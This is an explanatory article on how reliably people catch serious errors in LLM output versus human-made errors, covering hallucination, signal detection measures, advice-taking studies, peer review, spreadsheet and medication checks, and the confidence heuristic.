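# How well people detect serious errors by large language models, compared with errors by other people

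## What it means to detect an error, and how detection is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text in reply to a written request. Developers fit a statistical model to an enormous body of text, then train it further so that its answers do well with human raters and on tests. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a familiar example. People use LLMs for advice, summaries, drafts and computer code, and some of the output is wrong. The usual safeguard is a person who reads the output and notices the error. Experiments can measure how often people notice, and whether they do better or worse when another person made the error, but the results depend a good deal on what the experimenter counts as noticing.

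Contracts and laws already give people the job of detecting AI errors. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review "as appropriate", before they use or share it, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* put the same duty on companies. The human oversight provision of the European Union's AI Act (the European Commission's *Article 14*) requires providers to build systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can spot anomalies and disregard or reverse an output. The overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for contrary evidence oneself.

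In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but warn that it fails easily. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source LLM, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination.

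Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers fit the model to the overall pattern of a body of text. A model that generated only valid statements could also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, so generating is at least as hard as sorting. From this they derive that, when possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones, a pretrained model's error rate when generating is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting. For example, birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

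Later training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance. But most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Human raters add to the pressure, since they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, a problem that *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) covers at length. There is also a more pessimistic mathematical result, from Xu and colleagues in 2024, which appears in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026): no LLM can be free of hallucination on every possible input. (That leaves room for very low error rates on the inputs people actually type.)

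People also bluff, and can state falsehoods fluently. Kalai and colleagues point out that students guess in exams for the same reason LLMs do, though they think people learn outside school the value of saying that they are unsure. A detection rate for LLM errors therefore means little without a rate for human errors to compare it with.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and sensitivity

A serious error is a mistake that would change a decision or cause harm if the reader acted on it. A wrong dose in a medical summary is serious, but a misspelt drug name that any pharmacist would recognise usually is not. The AI Act lists health, safety and fundamental rights as things oversight should protect, which gives some idea of the harms at stake. But experiments have no common scale of severity, and a laboratory error is often serious only in the sense that it leads a participant to the wrong answer.

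Detecting an error means identifying a wrong statement as wrong. To do this, readers need a reason to doubt the statement, which can come from their own knowledge, a contradiction in the text, or an outside source, but often they have none. In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) call users "epistemically dependent" on a system when they have no independent way to verify its output.

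The detection rate is the share of wrong statements that a reader identifies as wrong. It is nearly useless on its own, because a reader who marks every statement as wrong has a detection rate of 100%. Measuring detection therefore also requires the false alarm rate, the share of correct statements that the reader marks as wrong. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates the general point with a memory test. A participant who says "yes, I saw that one" to all 25 faces from an earlier list may have an excellent memory or none at all, and the only way to find out is to test unfamiliar faces too. Wixted says that testing only one kind of item is still a surprisingly common mistake.

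Signal detection theory, the framework that Wixted describes, treats each judgment as a measurement with noise in it. Applied to error detection, it works like this. Every statement gives the reader some feeling that something is off. Wrong statements give a stronger feeling on average, but the two ranges overlap: some errors feel fine and some truths feel odd. The reader sets a threshold and flags whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

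d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reader who flags wrong and correct statements equally often has a d′ of 0, which means they do no better than chance at telling the two apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed this framework for people who check AI output in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. It treats sensitivity and response bias, the readiness to report an error on given evidence, as separate quantities. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applied the framework in two online experiments in which participants validated information that an AI had extracted.

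Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are seriously wrong, and that a reader flags 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. The reader catches 30 errors, misses 20, and raises 190 false alarms on the 950 correct statements. Only 30 of the 220 flags, or about 14%, mark a real error. Sensitivity is z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1.

The 14% figure is low mostly because errors are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 statements were wrong, the same reader would catch 300 and raise 100 false alarms, and 75% of the flags would be right. An experiment that makes half of its items wrong can therefore measure d′ accurately and still overstate how often a reader's flags would be right in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

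Readers with the same sensitivity can also behave very differently. In the table below, d′ stays at 1.1 and only the reader's threshold changes.

| Correct statements flagged | Wrong statements flagged | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Flags that are right | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 21 | 95 | 18% | 88% |
| 20% | 60% | 30 | 190 | 14% | 79% |
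| 50% | 86% | 43 | 475 | 8% | 52% |

Overall accuracy, shown in the last column, is misleading when errors are rare, because a reader who never flags anything still gets most verdicts right (95% here). Another common measure is the truth advantage, the amount by which people accept true claims more often than false ones from the same kind of source. It equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 33, 40 and 36 percentage points in the three rows. Wixted objects to this subtraction because the result changes even when the reader's ability to tell wrong from right does not, as happens here.

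This matters when comparing sources because, if an "AI" label makes readers more suspicious of everything in a text, their detection rate and false alarm rate both rise with no gain in sensitivity. Researchers measure the threshold with c = −[z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2. The reader in the middle row has a c of 0.29, which indicates a mild reluctance to flag.

The measure can't be calculated directly for someone who catches all 25 errors out of 25, because z has no finite value at a detection rate of 1. A standard fix replaces that rate with (25 − 0.5)/25 = 0.98. The formula also assumes that feelings of doubt vary as much for wrong statements as for correct ones, which often doesn't hold in real data. When it doesn't, researchers can use the area under a curve of detection rates against false alarm rates at many thresholds. Or they can show readers two statements at once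 and ask which is wrong, which removes the threshold.

People easily confuse sensitivity with calibration, which is the agreement between a source's stated or perceived confidence and its actual accuracy. If a source is well calibrated, the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A source that attaches "70% sure" to every claim and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reader find the 30% of claims that are wrong. Cacioli (2026) makes a related criticism in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, arguing that the usual calibration metrics for LLMs mix the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with a general tendency to sound sure.

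### Detectable errors and safe sources

A high detection rate does not make a source safe, because the number of uncaught errors also depends on how often the source is wrong. Suppose one source is wrong 10% of the time and its readers catch 60% of its errors. Uncaught errors then make up 4% of its statements. If a second source is wrong 3% of the time and its readers catch only 20% of its errors, the figure is 2.4%. Readers catch the second source's errors at a third of the rate, but a smaller share of its statements are uncaught errors. This would be true even if they caught none, since the share would then be 3%. Readers of the first source would have to catch 76% of its errors to bring its share down to 2.4%.

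A finding that people miss more LLM errors than human errors is therefore not enough to decide whom to ask, because the choice depends on how often each source errs as well. The calculation also treats all errors as equal, whereas Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. If an average uncaught error from the more accurate source did twice the damage, its 2.4% would count as 4.8% and the ranking of the two sources would reverse. False alarms do harm too, because they waste time and lead readers to reject good advice.

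### What following wrong advice shows

Much of the evidence comes from studies in which participants are never asked to mark errors. In a judge–adviser experiment, a design that Sniezek and Buckley set out in 1995, a person (the judge) answers a question, receives advice, and may then revise the answer. Some experimenters also give ground-truth feedback, meaning they reveal the correct answer afterwards, so the judge can see how good the adviser is. The first advisers were human. Studies with AI advisers surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), typically with systems that return a single label such as a diagnosis. The design fits LLMs less well, because an LLM's answer is often several paragraphs with one wrong claim among many correct ones, and a reader can accept most of it and reject the rest.

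When the answer is a number, researchers measure influence by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

In an example from Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, a judge first estimates 150, hears advice of 163 and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, so the weight on it is 5/13, or about 0.38. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. An average can mislead, because if three people adopt the advice and seven decline it, the mean is 0.3 even though nobody compromised. Himmelstein and Budescu propose a model that treats declining, adopting and compromising as separate responses. The distance between the advice and the first estimate may matter too, since a number that is far off is easier to doubt than one that is close, and *Effects of distance between initial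 estimates and advice on advice utilization* is about that variable.

When the answer is a choice, the usual measure is the follow rate, the share of trials on which a person adopts the adviser's answer. When the advice is wrong, a higher follow rate roughly indicates less detection. Suppose the advice is wrong on 100 trials and the final answer matches it on 50. If people had already chosen that same wrong answer on 30 of those 50 before seeing the advice, the adviser changed at most 20 answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that nobody can infer reliance from the outcome when the first decision and the advice agree. An experiment that collects no first answers needs a control group working alone, or researchers will attribute to the adviser mistakes that people would have made anyway.

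A person may also doubt the advice but follow it anyway, because time is short or because they lack the authority to overrule the system. A follow rate therefore combines failures to detect an error with failures to intervene. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the two, and they worry about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

The proxy can also overstate detection. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people tend to weight their own opinion above an adviser's, so a judge who sticks with a first answer may be stubborn and have noticed no error. It is more useful to compare how people treat wrong advice with how they treat right advice from the same adviser.

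### Overreliance and underreliance

Most researchers use "overreliance" for accepting wrong advice and "underreliance" for rejecting right advice, but they do not always apply these terms to the same events. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three classification schemes. All three classify it as a bad outcome when a judge starts out right, gets wrong advice and switches. They differ on a judge who starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and ends up right. One scheme classifies this as appropriate reliance, another as beneficial under-reliance, and the third has no name for it. This disagreement is awkward because the judge may well have detected the adviser's error.

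*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) sets a different standard: whether the AI's advice is better or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time, and a judge who is right 60% of the time alone cannot tell the adviser's good answers from the bad. The judge does best by always following the advice, but then has an error detection rate of zero. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does not count such blanket compliance as appropriate reliance, however well it scores. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss, one from following advice too often or too rarely and the other from failing to tell good recommendations from bad. The second matters more for error detection, and a low follow rate does not show that it is small.

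### Comparing a human source with an AI source

There are two ways to find out whether people catch errors better when the source is human.

One way is to hold the text fixed and change the source label, the statement of whether a person, an AI or both wrote it. For example, half of the readers see a paragraph under a doctor's name and half see the same paragraph under an LLM's. Any difference between the groups must come from what they believe about the source. Labels can matter even when the product is the same. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, cites an experiment in which listeners valued AI-generated music as highly as human music until they learned its origin. But using identical text removes every difference in how people and LLMs go wrong, including the kinds of mistake they make and how sure they sound while making them. A label experiment therefore can't show whether LLM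 errors are hard to catch because of how they look on the page. Also, at least one of the labels is usually false, and readers who suspect this may ignore it.

The alternative is to collect real text from people and from LLMs, hide the source, and see which errors readers catch. This keeps the natural differences in the writing but removes the reader's knowledge of who wrote it, which people usually have in ordinary use, as when they type a question into ChatGPT. The researcher also has to match the material. If the human errors concern arithmetic and the LLM errors concern obscure case law, a gap in detection rates reflects the subjects as much as the sources. Readers may also guess at the source even when it is hidden. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) reports a d′ for how well participants judged whether their teammates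 were humans or AI. The formula is the same as for error detection, but it measures a different ability. A reader can be good at recognising an LLM's prose and very bad at finding the false sentence in it, so a d′ for recognising the source can't be used as a measure of error detection.

A researcher could cross the two designs by showing natural text from each source under each label, with both wrong and correct statements in every combination. This would separate the effect of the writing from the effect of readers' beliefs about its source. It would also show whether the two effects interact, for instance whether an "AI" label helps readers only with the sort of mistake they expect an AI to make.

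## How well people catch other people's mistakes

The most useful evidence on how well people catch a colleague's errors comes from studies in which the researchers knew where the errors were, usually because they had planted them.

### Peer review

Journals ask specialists, called peer reviewers, to judge a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. Reviewers know the subject and know that their job is to find faults, so one might expect them to catch a large share of errors.

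Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Smith, who was then the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review* (1997) that the median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The team published the full study in 1998. They mainly wanted to know whether reviewers do better when they can't see the authors' names or when they have to sign their reports. They found no significant differences between the groups in the number of errors found, even though one group didn't know it was in a study.

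In the same year, Baxt and colleagues sent 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Even reviewers who recommended rejection found only 39% of the major errors, while those who recommended acceptance found 17%.

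The largest study is a trial at the *BMJ* with about 600 reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent all three to the same reviewers over the course of the trial. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29%, 30% and 33%. They most often caught biased randomization, meaning that the trial in the paper had not assigned participants to treatments fairly by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

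A reviewer doesn't need to find nine fatal flaws to reject a paper. Some may have stopped after three, so these percentages may understate how many flaws reviewers could have found. But about a quarter of the reviewers without training recommended something other than rejection for the second paper.

The trial mainly tested training. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) gave one group of reviewers a full-day workshop, another a package to work through at home, and a control group no training. On the next paper, the home group found an average of 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. On the third paper, about six months later, the gap had narrowed, with averages of 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' initial performance. Over 80% of the trained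 reviewers had expected their reviews to improve.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 systematic review, found only one randomized trial that measured error detection. The review reports low-certainty evidence that training slightly improves detection, from 2.7 errors out of 9 to 3.25. (Those numbers appear to come from the third paper used in the *BMJ* trial.) Training may have helped reviewers see more errors, or it may have made them readier to criticise. The home-trained group recommended rejecting the second paper 92% of the time, against 76% for the control group, and nobody counted how often reviewers criticised things that were fine.

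### Spreadsheets and computer code

People who build spreadsheets get about 95% to 98% of their formulas right, but they are much worse at finding formulas that somebody else got wrong. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reviewed nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total and reported an average detection rate of 60%. For a programmer inspecting code alone, he put the rate at 20% to 40%. His earlier paper, *Thinking is Bad* (2008), put it at 40% to 60%, so neither range is precise.

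Most of these experiments used planted errors, but *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) used errors that people had made naturally. Business students had built spreadsheets from a written description of a company, and 44 of these spreadsheets contained a total of 97 errors. Other students then inspected one spreadsheet each, knowing only that it might or might not be correct. They found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%.

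An average like this hides large differences between kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Share that a lone checker finds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling that isn't a word ("ther" for "there") | 85–95% | Panko, 2008 |
| Misspelling that happens to be another word ("love" for "live") | about 70% | Panko, 2008 |
| Typing or pointing slip in a spreadsheet | 85–99% | Panko, 2008 |
| Right plan, wrongly entered in the cell | 69% | Aurigemma and Panko |
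| Wrong plan, correctly entered | 48% | Aurigemma and Panko |
| Wrong formula | 40–60% | Panko, 2008 |
| Flaw in the whole model, such as something left out | about 0% | Panko, 2008 |

Checkers are good at catching errors that look wrong on the page but often miss errors that lie only in the reasoning. The zero in the last row is probably too low. Panko calls these numbers rough, and when Anderson tested 65 experienced spreadsheet users in 2004, 58% of them noticed that a formula omitted a variable. That was the highest detection rate for any of the 15 planted errors. The average was 37%, and only 2% noticed a fault in the handling of dates around the year 2000.

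Because individual inspectors miss many errors, software companies inspect code in teams. If three inspectors each catch 40% of the errors and work independently, together they should catch 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. That is within the range of 60% to 80% that *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) gives for a round of team inspection. But this calculation overestimates the rate, because an error that is hard for one inspector tends to be hard for the others. For example, three people who each have a 2% chance of noticing the date fault would together catch it about 6% of the time.

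### Medicines

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a high-risk drug before a patient gets it. Errors at this step are serious because the wrong drug can kill the patient.

*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff had to prepare and give an opioid while avoiding planted hazards. Only 55% noticed the allergy listed in the patient's record, and the same percentage noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form. Slightly more noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match the name in the record (60%) or that a drug had expired (63%). The median participant completed only one of the seven items in a required double-check.

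In a small randomized trial in 2018, Douglass and colleagues tested how much a double-check helps nurses catch medication errors. They had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treat a simulated patient, with or without a double-check. All the pairs that double-checked caught a wrong vial, compared with 54% of those that single-checked. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 33% of the double-checking pairs caught it, compared with 9% of the others. With so few pairs, this second difference could be due to chance.

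Evidence from real wards is weaker. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say that double-checking leads to fewer medication errors than single-checking. Most studies in that review either didn't define an independent double-check or didn't investigate whether nurses adhered to it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* says that adherence is often inconsistent, for reasons that include interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse. It also says that a completed check may not have been independent. A nurse who hears "this is five milligrams, isn't it?" already expects five milligrams, which makes a wrong dose easier to miss.

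### Lies

Psychologists have run far more experiments on lies than on honest mistakes. In 2006, Bond and DePaulo combined the results of 206 reports in which 24,483 people, without training or special equipment, judged whether somebody was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

People can tell lies from truths slightly better than chance, and they lean towards believing what they hear. They detect 47% of lies and mistake 39% of truths for lies, which gives a d′ of about 0.2.

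The 54% figure from lie detection experiments measures how well people judge whether speakers believe what they are saying, so it isn't an estimate of how well people detect falsehoods in general. Somebody who makes an honest mistake believes it, so a perfect lie detector would miss every honest mistake. A typical judge in these experiments also watches a stranger talk about an opinion or an experience and has no way to check the content, whereas a reviewer can compare a faulty paper with what is known about the subject or notice that two of its numbers are inconsistent. Liars can also deliberately choose claims that are hard to check, which people making honest mistakes don't do.

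People who catch lies in everyday life mostly use evidence that laboratory studies remove. In 2002, Park and colleagues asked students how they had discovered a lie that someone told them. Most had learned of it afterwards, from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and hardly any had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. The 54% figure is more relevant to readers who know nothing about a subject and can judge only the source's manner. Even for them, it is a poor guide to how well they catch mistakes, because honest speakers often sound less sure when they are less likely to be right, and listeners use confidence as a cue.

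### Missing an error despite knowing the answer

Ignorance explains many missed errors. However, people also miss errors that contradict things they know perfectly well.

In 1981, Erickson and Mattson found that many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", even though they know that Noah had the ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It persists when experimenters warn people that some questions contain errors and let them answer "wrong", so haste and politeness don't fully explain it. The illusion depends on similarity of meaning. Moses and Noah are both old men in the Bible with stories about God and water, whereas hardly anybody accepts the question if it is about Richard Nixon. The usual explanation, which Reder and Kusbit set out in 1991, is that readers compare a sentence with memory only roughly and accept a partial match.

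Marsh and Umanath use the term "knowledge neglect" for the wider failure to apply what one knows to what one is reading. In 2013, Fazio, Marsh and colleagues asked people general knowledge questions and, two weeks later, had them read stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, some participants gave the story's error as their answer to a question they had previously got right, even when they had given the right answer with the highest confidence. Knowing a fact beforehand gave no measurable protection against being misled by the stories.

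Repetition has a similar effect. In a 2015 experiment by Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, people rated a false statement as truer if they had seen it before. One of these statements was that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. The effect also appeared among people who correctly called the skirt a kilt when asked directly.

In 2006, Marsh and Fazio tried to stop readers from repeating errors they had read in stories. A general warning that the stories contained errors did not help, and neither did making the stories easier to read, which should have left more attention for checking. Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the number of errors they later repeated, but did not eliminate them. So people can apply their knowledge to a text better than they usually do, but they seem to need a task that keeps reminding them to do it.

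These experiments are limited evidence about serious errors. Readers lose nothing by overlooking that Moses wasn't on the ark, and they may suspend their doubts on purpose when they read fiction. A parent checking their child's drug dose would presumably read differently. Still, the studies show that testing what readers know isn't enough to predict which errors they will catch.

### Default trust or constant vigilance

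There are two main theories of why people accept false statements.

According to Levine's truth-default theory (2014), people normally take a message as honest and don't consider whether it is false until something triggers the question. A trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction, a conflict with known facts or a warning from somebody else. If the triggers are strong enough, the listener becomes suspicious and looks for evidence. Levine thinks this default is sensible because most people are honest most of the time. When Serota, Levine and Boster surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2010, 60% said they had told no lies the previous day, and 5% of respondents accounted for nearly half of all the lies.

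The arithmetic partly supports him. At Bond and DePaulo's rates (61% of truths and 47% of lies judged correctly), a listener who hears nine truths for every lie is right about 60% of the time. If nine statements in ten were lies, the same listener would be right only 48% of the time. Leaning towards belief helps when most statements are true, but it would mislead the listener if a source suddenly became unreliable.

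Sperber, Mercier and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2010, which they call epistemic vigilance. They argue from evolution that communication lasts only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers. Listeners who believed everything would be so easy to exploit that they would do better to stop listening, so people must have ways to filter what they hear. They judge whether the speaker is competent and well disposed towards them, and they compare what the speaker says with what they already believe. On this view, trust is like walking down a busy street, where pedestrians don't expect strangers to bump into them but pay just enough attention to react if somebody veers. Mercier goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are more prone to reject good information than to accept bad information.

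The theories overlap. Levine counts a conflict with known facts as a trigger, and people can notice such a conflict only by comparing the message with memory in some way. The theories differ on whether people make that comparison all the time or only start to evaluate a message once they have a reason to.

In 1993, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone published some of the best-known evidence for default belief. Participants read crime reports in which red type marked the false statements, and some had to watch for certain digits at the same time. Those with the extra task recommended prison terms of about 11 years when the false statements made the crime look worse, and about 6 years when they made it look milder. The false statements made little difference to the terms recommended by the other readers. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people at first believe what they read and need effort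 to undo that belief. The Moses illusion and the experiments with stories are consistent with this conclusion.

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann challenged that conclusion in 2009. They noted that Gilbert's readers knew nothing about the crimes, so they could identify false statements only by the red type. When the researchers used statements that people could easily judge for themselves, such as "soft soap is edible", distraction no longer made people believe the false ones. They also showed sentences one word at a time and asked only whether a word was spelled correctly. People were slower to answer "yes" when the word completed a false sentence, which is hard to explain unless readers check plausibility without being asked. There is also evidence that people filter information by its source. Koenig, Clément and Harris found in 2004 that young children who have heard one adult misname familiar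 objects prefer to learn new words from a different adult. Yaniv's finding that people give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's is also hard to reconcile with any claim that belief is automatic.

The evidence seems to suggest that people always check what they are told, but only roughly. They notice the error when told that soap is edible or asked about Nixon's ark, but often miss it when asked about Moses's ark. Epistemic vigilance better explains how people respond to blatant falsehoods. When a falsehood is plausible and people have no reason to doubt the source, they tend to accept it, much as Levine says, even if they know the truth.

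Neither theory does much to explain why people missed errors in peer review or the spreadsheet experiments. Their task was to find faults, so they already had a trigger to look for them. They may instead have missed errors because they lacked the relevant knowledge, didn't think to apply it, or stopped looking.

### What these figures leave out

Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Aurigemma and Panko argue that people tend to plant simple errors that are easy to define, and their results show how misleading planted errors can be. In an earlier study, the two best software tools for checking spreadsheets had scored 80% and 84% on planted errors. When Aurigemma and Panko had five students run two such tools on natural errors, the tools usefully flagged an error in 5 of 970 opportunities. People detected 56% of the natural errors, close to the usual 50% to 60% or so for planted ones,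 which is some reassurance that planted errors give a fair estimate of human performance. The evidence from peer review is less reassuring. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials, compared with about 30% of the major errors that researchers had planted at the *BMJ*. The two figures concern different kinds of fault, so the gap may mean little.

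The errors people make naturally also differ from an LLM's. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, classified 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. In 49 of them, the writer had chosen a wrong character with the right sound, used the wrong unit, or got the size of a number wrong (for example, two tons for 20,000 tons). Only one of 620 false answers from two collections of LLM hallucinations contained such an error. Researchers deliberately induced the hallucinations in one of the collections, and Iwamoto and colleagues did not test which errors readers notice more often. But if people catch slips best, as the spreadsheet work suggests, then part of their success at catching human errors comes from mistakes that LLMs seldom make.

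Planted errors are also usually more frequent than real ones. Schroter and colleagues say that *BMJ* reviewers wouldn't normally receive papers as poor as the ones used in their test. Serious errors may be rare in ordinary work, and people are worse at finding rare things. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same holds for text, people catch a smaller share of errors in everyday reading than in tests with planted errors.

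Reviewers' effort also varies, which affects the averages. Only 48% of the eligible reviewers agreed to join the *BMJ* trial, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67). The later averages therefore come from the more capable or more diligent reviewers. The reviewers also knew that the papers were part of a study, but it isn't clear whether this made them more or less careful. Some may have made less effort because they weren't paid, while others worked out that somebody had tampered with the papers and looked harder.

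The most serious gap in these results is that they don't include false alarms. The peer review experiments counted how many planted errors people found, and the results for the students' spreadsheets also list only detections. Nobody can calculate d′ without a false alarm rate, so a detection rate for LLM errors above the 30% or so in peer review could simply mean that people object to more of what an LLM writes.

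## Confidence and fluency as signs of accuracy

People who can't judge a claim can still judge whether the speaker sounds sure, hesitates or contradicts herself, and they treat this as evidence of whether she is right. This works to some extent with human speakers, but it can work with an LLM only if its wrong answers read differently from its right ones.

### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone named this habit the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three. Wake Forest University (2001) reported that, in experiments with 24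 stocks, two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

The students also thought that the overconfident adviser knew more and had made more "categorically correct" judgments, meaning ones on the right side of 50%. If a stock rises, an adviser who gave it a 60% chance and one who gave it a 95% chance were both categorically correct. Replacing 60% with 95% therefore affected how many correct judgments the students thought the adviser had made, but not the actual number.

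Confidence can also make people less credible when they make a visible mistake, as Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues showed with courtroom witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes both of their experiments. In one, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript in which the key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness also mistakenly claimed that a thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was. An uncertain witness who had made the mistake was as likely to bring about a guilty verdict as a sure witness who hadn't.

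That is only about 12 students per version, but the other experiment, with 103 participants, had a similar result. Two witnesses gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, and participants initially believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

Tenney and colleagues think that people use a mistake to judge a witness's calibration, or how well the witness's confidence matches their accuracy. If a witness was sure of something and wrong, their confidence about the rest counts for less, but a mistake they had expressed doubt about does little damage. In 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses to an accident, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. They argue that people assume confidence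 is a valid cue until they get evidence about calibration. The Association for Psychological Science's *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies* reports that a witness with mixed confidence can even become more believable than one who is sure throughout, if the error turns out to be in a statement made with low confidence.

The experimenters told participants in these experiments about the mistake, but someone reading about an unfamiliar subject usually has nobody to point it out. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how much this matters. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate the weight of five strangers from photographs of the head and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then gave a ten-pound range, with high confidence for some participants and low confidence for others. Each participant's adviser was either right about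 all five photographs or wrong about all five.

When participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, they gave the confident but wrong adviser the lowest credibility rating, at 2.39. An equally wrong adviser who sounded unsure got 2.98, and a confident adviser who was right got 4.41. Without this feedback, the adviser's accuracy made no difference to how far participants moved from their own estimate toward the adviser's. They moved 93% of the way when the adviser sounded confident and 60% when the adviser sounded unsure.

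A third group could give up a lottery ticket to get feedback. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. An adviser's confidence therefore made people less likely to get the feedback that would have made that confidence backfire.

### When confidence is informative

Trusting confident people can be reasonable. Sah and colleagues note that confidence and accuracy often go together when experimenters let advisers express their own level of confidence, although the relationship can be weak and is sometimes absent. It exists partly because people who are confidently wrong tend to face consequences.

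Suppose a speaker gains 2 points of reputation for a confident claim that is right and loses 6 for one that is wrong. A hedged claim gains 1 point either way. If p is the chance of being right, a confident claim gains 2p − 6(1 − p) points on average, which is more than 1 only if p is above 87.5%. This speaker should sound sure only when very likely to be right, so listeners can learn something from the tone. If confident mistakes lose no points, the threshold drops to 50%. If nobody checks and a confident claim always gains 2 points, the speaker does best to sound sure about everything, and listeners learn nothing from the tone.

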